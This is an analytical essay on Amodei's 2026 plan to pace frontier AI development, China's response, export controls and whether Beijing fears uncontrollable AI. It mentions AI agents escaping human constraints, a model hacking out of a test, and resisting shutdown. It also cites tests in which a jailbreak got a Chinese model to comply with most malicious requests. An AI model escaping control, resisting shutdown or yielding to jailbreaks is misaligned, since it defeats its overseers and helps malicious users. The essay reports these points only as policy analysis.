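If China slowed down as well, the length of the American lead would matter much less. The third step would aim for that, but Amodei also asked for measures that Beijing was bound to resent. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, stop smuggling, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted a crackdown on unauthorized distillation.

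Beijing responded within days. The Foreign Ministry called the talk of pacing "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). The Commerce Ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that America seeks "technological hegemony", although, as Stan's article points out, it was a chief executive's blog post, not White House policy. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people say its technology decides national security.

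Xiang's description of the plan is accurate. Amodei would be asking China to slow down while American controls keep it behind. The benefits he offered in 2024 were for supporters of democracy, so Beijing has little reason to agree unless it fears the technology itself or Washington offers it something else.

Amodei's language may also make cooperation harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study didn't cover the leaders who would decide. I suspect Chinese officials care more about the chips than about how he describes China.

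Some Chinese engineers share this distrust. The day after Amodei's essay came out, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post that went viral. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply advanced AI cheaply to everyone, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control the best of it. Liu expected AI to match his own work within a year and mourned this, but he kept going because he thought other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Amodei gives much the same reason for not stopping.

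Bauschard cites a more serious danger from a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine. The report warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. A two-year American lead would give Anthropic the most time for safety work but might also alarm Beijing the most.

Cooperation is still possible. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s while it and its allies were withholding advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", but he thought the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. "Even the Chinese don't want that," he said. Shultz took offense at the word "even". A bioweapons treaty would be far easier to reach than a deal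 on pacing, because neither government would have to give up an advantage it wants.

Scott Singer, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects geopolitics and isn't permanent. He suggests Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He also warns that the methods for verifying such promises are at an early stage. Any deal on pacing would probably require something like Amodei's embedded evaluators inside Chinese labs, and Beijing would presumably want the same access to American labs.

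### Would slowing down help China?

Some Americans and Europeans made the opposite complaint. Trump responded to the essay by saying that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Leavy sees two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

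Amodei's condition about the lead is his answer to the first worry, since democracies that slow down by less than their lead stay in front, but it doesn't answer the second. Leavy points out that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months, and that much of the developing world is starting to use Chinese AI. If America required every model to have an owner who can withdraw it, its companies could hardly release open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that millions of people have copied. China could then gain users worldwide while its best models were still months behind. Anthropic counted sales abroad as one of the four fronts of the contest in its May paper, so by its standards this would be a real loss.

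### Altman's support and the Washington summit

Altman began talking about pacing AI development before Amodei's essay appeared. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for the tools to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and on the same day Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to the economics blog Noahpinion. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that by the evening of September 12, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly backed Amodei's plan. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

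This was a considerable change for Altman, who in his 2024 op-ed had wanted America to build faster. He now supported a plan that included coordination with authoritarian governments, which was closer to the international agency he had suggested in the same op-ed.

Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping came to Washington for a summit with Trump. Altman was on the guest list for the state dinner, along with Musk, Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai (Wang, 2026, *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders*). Shultz was relieved that the list included Altman and not Amodei, whom he accused of "saber-rattling".

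The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

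A channel for incidents doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI, so it falls far short of Amodei's third step. Still, China agreed to it while American chip controls were in force and less than two weeks after its ministries had denounced the essay. That is some evidence that the controls don't rule out cooperation on small things. The American government was also an obstacle to broader cooperation. Singer's colleague Anton Leicht pointed out that it would have to want pacing too, and that Trump had indicated he wasn't interested.

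### The proposals of late November

In a sequel published on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote he applauded the new incident channel. He evidently did not accept that he had to choose between the two aims.

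Most of the sequel is about American law. Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and thresholds that would hold back a model until its safety had caught up. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. He suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Three waits of 60 days, or two of 90, add up to about six months, so in theory two or three generations of models could use up the whole American lead. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models during the waits.

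Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay sets Anthropic back against OpenAI and Google, but those companies can keep going, so America's lead over China would shrink only if they all waited.

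On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, and Amodei gave OpenAI credit for it. If only American labs signed such an agreement, Amodei's condition would apply to it as well, and they could stay below a limit only until Chinese labs caught up.

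By then Washington had granted one of Amodei's requests. Since November 19, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) see the new policies as an American escalation and estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China anyway. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to offshore computing power. That could lengthen the American lead and, by Amodei's reasoning, the time available for safety work. But the rule doesn't require American labs to use that time for safety, and Anthropic's delays are voluntary.

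## Do these leaders credit the Chinese leadership with any caution?

Altman and Amodei both want the United States to talk to China about AI safety. But in their main writings on China, neither suggests that China's leaders might slow AI down for fear of losing control of it. Where they mention such worries in China, they attribute them to researchers.

### What OpenAI has said

In June 2023, a year before his op-ed, Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. He wanted China to play a key role in shaping the guardrails for advanced AI, according to Zheng in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. He said that China has some of the world's best AI researchers, and that alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, needs the best minds from everywhere. He praised Chinese researchers but implied nothing about whether Chinese officials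 were worried.

In his 2024 op-ed, Altman wanted to keep talking to China to reduce catastrophic risks. Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, took him to mean that America has no choice but to do so, given China's size and influence. Chavez also noted that Altman did not discuss how China would respond to his plan. A large country's cooperation is worth having whether its leaders are careful or reckless, so the op-ed doesn't show whether Altman thought China's leaders were cautious.

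In the March 2025 submission, Lehane did not credit anyone in China with caution. He treated the CCP's power over Chinese companies only as an advantage in the race, and did not consider that the party could also order them to stop.

### What Amodei has said

Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that evenly matched rivals would rationally keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger". His reasoning applied to any two rivals in what he called "Hobbesian international anarchy", whether or not one of them was authoritarian. He said a truly convincing demonstration that AI was about to endanger human civilization might change the situation. He didn't think anyone had one yet, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing it was their "number one task".

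Amodei understood, secondhand, that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and had found little interest. He was skeptical of cooperation but thought America should try it, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. When the host, Jordan Schneider, brought up Xi Jinping's decision to take climate change seriously, Amodei replied that China had not always kept its climate commitments.

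After that, Amodei sounded more certain. In an August 2025 podcast interview with John Collison, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he ruled out a pause because America's adversaries would not stop. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement.

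Both reasons apply to democracies too. One law can bind all American companies, but Beijing can also bind all of its own, probably with less trouble from courts and lobbyists. His claim must therefore be that China's leaders would not want to stop, or that nobody could check whether they had. Verification is a serious problem, but it would remain even if China's leaders were very cautious.

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic says that "increasing numbers of researchers" in China's labs and policy community are concerned about safety, but it attributes no such concern to the leadership. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts and expects engagement to go best when America has a large lead.

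In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he wanted his democratic coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that stayed committed to repression. Three months later, he included authoritarian governments in the last step of his plan for slowing down. But he also wrote in the same essay, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that projects associated with the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

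Amodei wrote "will" rather than "might", and his comparison with Chinese labs makes American companies look better. The incident that had alarmed him involved OpenAI's agents, and he added that similar but less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese labs may well be more careless, but American companies were clearly taking alignment risks too.

Amodei came closest to crediting Beijing with caution when he told CBS News that "even the Chinese" don't want AI to help make biological weapons. But a government can fear that people will misuse AI in this way without worrying that AI itself will stop obeying.

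### Does a desire for control speed AI up or slow it down?

OpenAI and Amodei assume that authoritarian rule helps a country develop AI faster. The party can direct money, electricity and engineers to AI, and voters can't stop it. If they are right, we would expect Beijing to make AGI a national goal, concentrate its scarce chips in its best labs, and press on despite warnings.

The opposite view is that the CCP's authoritarianism gives it reason to be cautious about AI. The party does not tolerate independent newspapers or courts, and it has humbled its own technology billionaires when they became too influential, so it would be strange for it to welcome a machine that is smarter than its officials and might not obey them. If it lost control of its AI, it could lose power over China, a greater loss than the bankruptcy an American company might face. On this view, Beijing should prefer narrow,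 practical uses of AI, require proof that more powerful systems can be controlled before allowing them, and be interested in a deal that also binds the United States.

A desire for control gives the CCP reasons for both speed and caution, so neither view is quite right. Amodei's best argument about autocrats is that AI could replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order. The party should therefore be keen on obedient AI and afraid of disobedient AI, and what it does will depend on whether it can tell the two apart. Developers can't yet do that reliably. Leaders who cared only about control could still be reckless if they believed an engineer who told them the system was safe.

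Bauschard criticizes Amodei for warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that the same systems will remain obedient tools of the state. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei considers both cases. He expects Chinese projects to run the risk of misaligned AI and adds that, "even if they avoid those risks", China could dominate democracies militarily. But he does not consider whether the risk of misalignment might make Chinese leaders hesitate.

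### What Chinese policy suggests

Chinese policy does not look much like a crash program to build AGI. The main national program is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It has targets for spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and it doesn't mention AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is tentative about AGI. The state also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, and the chips are spread among many companies.

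Anthropic describes Beijing's priorities similarly. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at the company, told a Senate committee that the CCP is "doubling down on AI diffusion", which means getting AI into wide use. The May paper likewise describes AI+ as a policy for bringing AI into the economy and the state. Anthropic considers this threatening because a country that uses slightly weaker AI everywhere could still come out ahead, but this is a different threat from a government racing to build superintelligence first.

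Anthropic also gives evidence against the idea that the party can speed up progress with money. Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and it began its largest chip programs years before the American export controls. Yet the paper concludes that China's chipmakers are far behind and its labs lack the computing power to compete. State funding seems to have worked much less well for advanced chips than Lehane's description of the CCP would suggest.

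None of this proves that Chinese leaders are cautious. There are at least three reasons why a government might not race to AGI:

- It fears losing control of the technology.
- It doesn't believe that AGI is coming soon, and would rather have better factories and hospitals.
- It would like to race but doesn't have the chips.

A leadership with any of these reasons could have written the AI+ Initiative, but the reasons would lead to different behavior as AI improves. Fearful leaders would become more willing to slow down. Skeptical leaders might start racing as soon as they changed their minds. Leaders who only lacked chips would speed up once they had them, which is why Amodei wants to keep chips from China.

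The best recent evidence of fear is "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay also makes simple disbelief a less likely explanation, but it doesn't commit Beijing to limiting anything.

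Also in November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported that month in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The standards could be a policy response to fears about AI, depending on what they require. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials often also use it for political security. The standards would be evidence of caution if they made labs test whether a model resists shutdown, but not if they only made labs check its answers about Tiananmen Square.

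The party has long practice in censorship. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and much of the assessment concerns political content. This concern is different from a fear of runaway AI, because a model can give orthodox answers about the party and still hack its way out of a test. A blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu illustrates the difference. In the passage that Zhang translates, Liu breaks off a sentence about communism because it might not get past the censors, then writes freely that everyone in the industry is "fixated on destroying themselves".

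Beijing's attitude to open-weight models counts against the idea that China's leaders are cautious. Users can remove whatever safeguards such a model has. We might expect a government that feared uncontrollable AI to stop these releases, but Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private, though that could be for commercial reasons. According to the May paper, the Chinese army is also buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

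### What the labs' safety records can and can't show

Anthropic's evidence for Chinese carelessness is mainly about companies. Its May paper reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Labs may run tests they don't publish, so these figures measure openness as well as care, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished tests.

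The paper's best-known figure comes from the government testers at CAISI. When they used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is large enough that small changes in the test would hardly matter. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, but the pattern seems to have continued. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than the leading American models.

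These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they are weak evidence of whether Xi Jinping fears losing control of AI. The jailbreak test measures whether a model will help a malicious person, not whether it will obey its developer. It also measures a company's work rather than a government's attitude, so the American score of 8% isn't evidence that Trump is cautious about AI.

The comparison with America is imperfect, because the CCP has much more power over Chinese companies than the White House has over American ones. It already makes them submit chatbots for assessment. It could add tests for weapons and loss of control and require labs to publish the results. Most labs published nothing, which suggests that, as of 2025, Beijing had not made such testing a priority. This is better evidence than the 94% figure that the leadership isn't cautious, and the promised standards will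 show whether its priorities have changed.

Anthropic's claim that Chinese researchers are concerned is better supported. For example, a center at Fudan University has published a detailed account of Anthropic's proposal for leading labs to slow or pause training together, including its aim of gaining time for alignment research. But the experts interested in a pause don't decide whether China joins one.

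### Could the belief in a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to gain a decisive advantage through AGI. He calls the idea that both countries are in such a race a "dangerous fiction" because American leaders could make it true by believing it. They would build faster, relax their safety rules, restrict China's chips and give up on agreements. Chinese leaders who had been content to put AI into factories would then see a hostile country trying to gain permanent superiority over them, and they would have good reason to start racing.

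The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* observes that many American policymakers and think tanks treat the contest as zero-sum because they believe whoever first reaches something like AGI will use it to win. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei's January essay, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers becomes "suicidally reckless".

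There are signs that American progress can provoke this reaction. When Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes this as proof of how far ahead America is, but the analyst was also reacting to a powerful American model by worrying about falling behind, which is how Ó hÉigeartaigh's process would begin. Still, one analyst's reaction doesn't establish what the Politburo thinks, and Beijing still agreed to a channel for AI incidents in September.

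The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that America needs a lead even if Beijing isn't racing. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier without a national AGI project, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said AGI is his company's goal. If those companies build dangerous AI, it won't matter much that the Five-Year Plan was tentative. Chinese leaders could also change their minds within weeks of seeing what such a model can do, but America would need years to build a lead. And China's ambitions did not come from the American story, since Beijing announced its 2030 goal five years before the main chip controls and seven years before Altman's op-ed.

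This reply justifies guarding model weights and keeping some lead, but not treating a Chinese refusal as certain. American leaders can make an offer to find out whether Beijing would cooperate, and they need not slow down until they can verify that China is doing the same. If they wrongly assume that Beijing would never cooperate, they won't make a serious offer and may never discover the mistake. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued before the September summit that AI control lacks time more than anything else, and that the two countries could help create it together.

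Amodei's own change of mind makes Chinese caution easier to imagine. In February 2025 he thought the evidence of danger was too weak to move either government. By September 2026 the OpenAI incident had helped persuade him to ask for a slowdown, even though his company had a great deal to lose. Chinese leaders can read about the same incident, and they have at least as much reason as he does to fear AI that ignores instructions.
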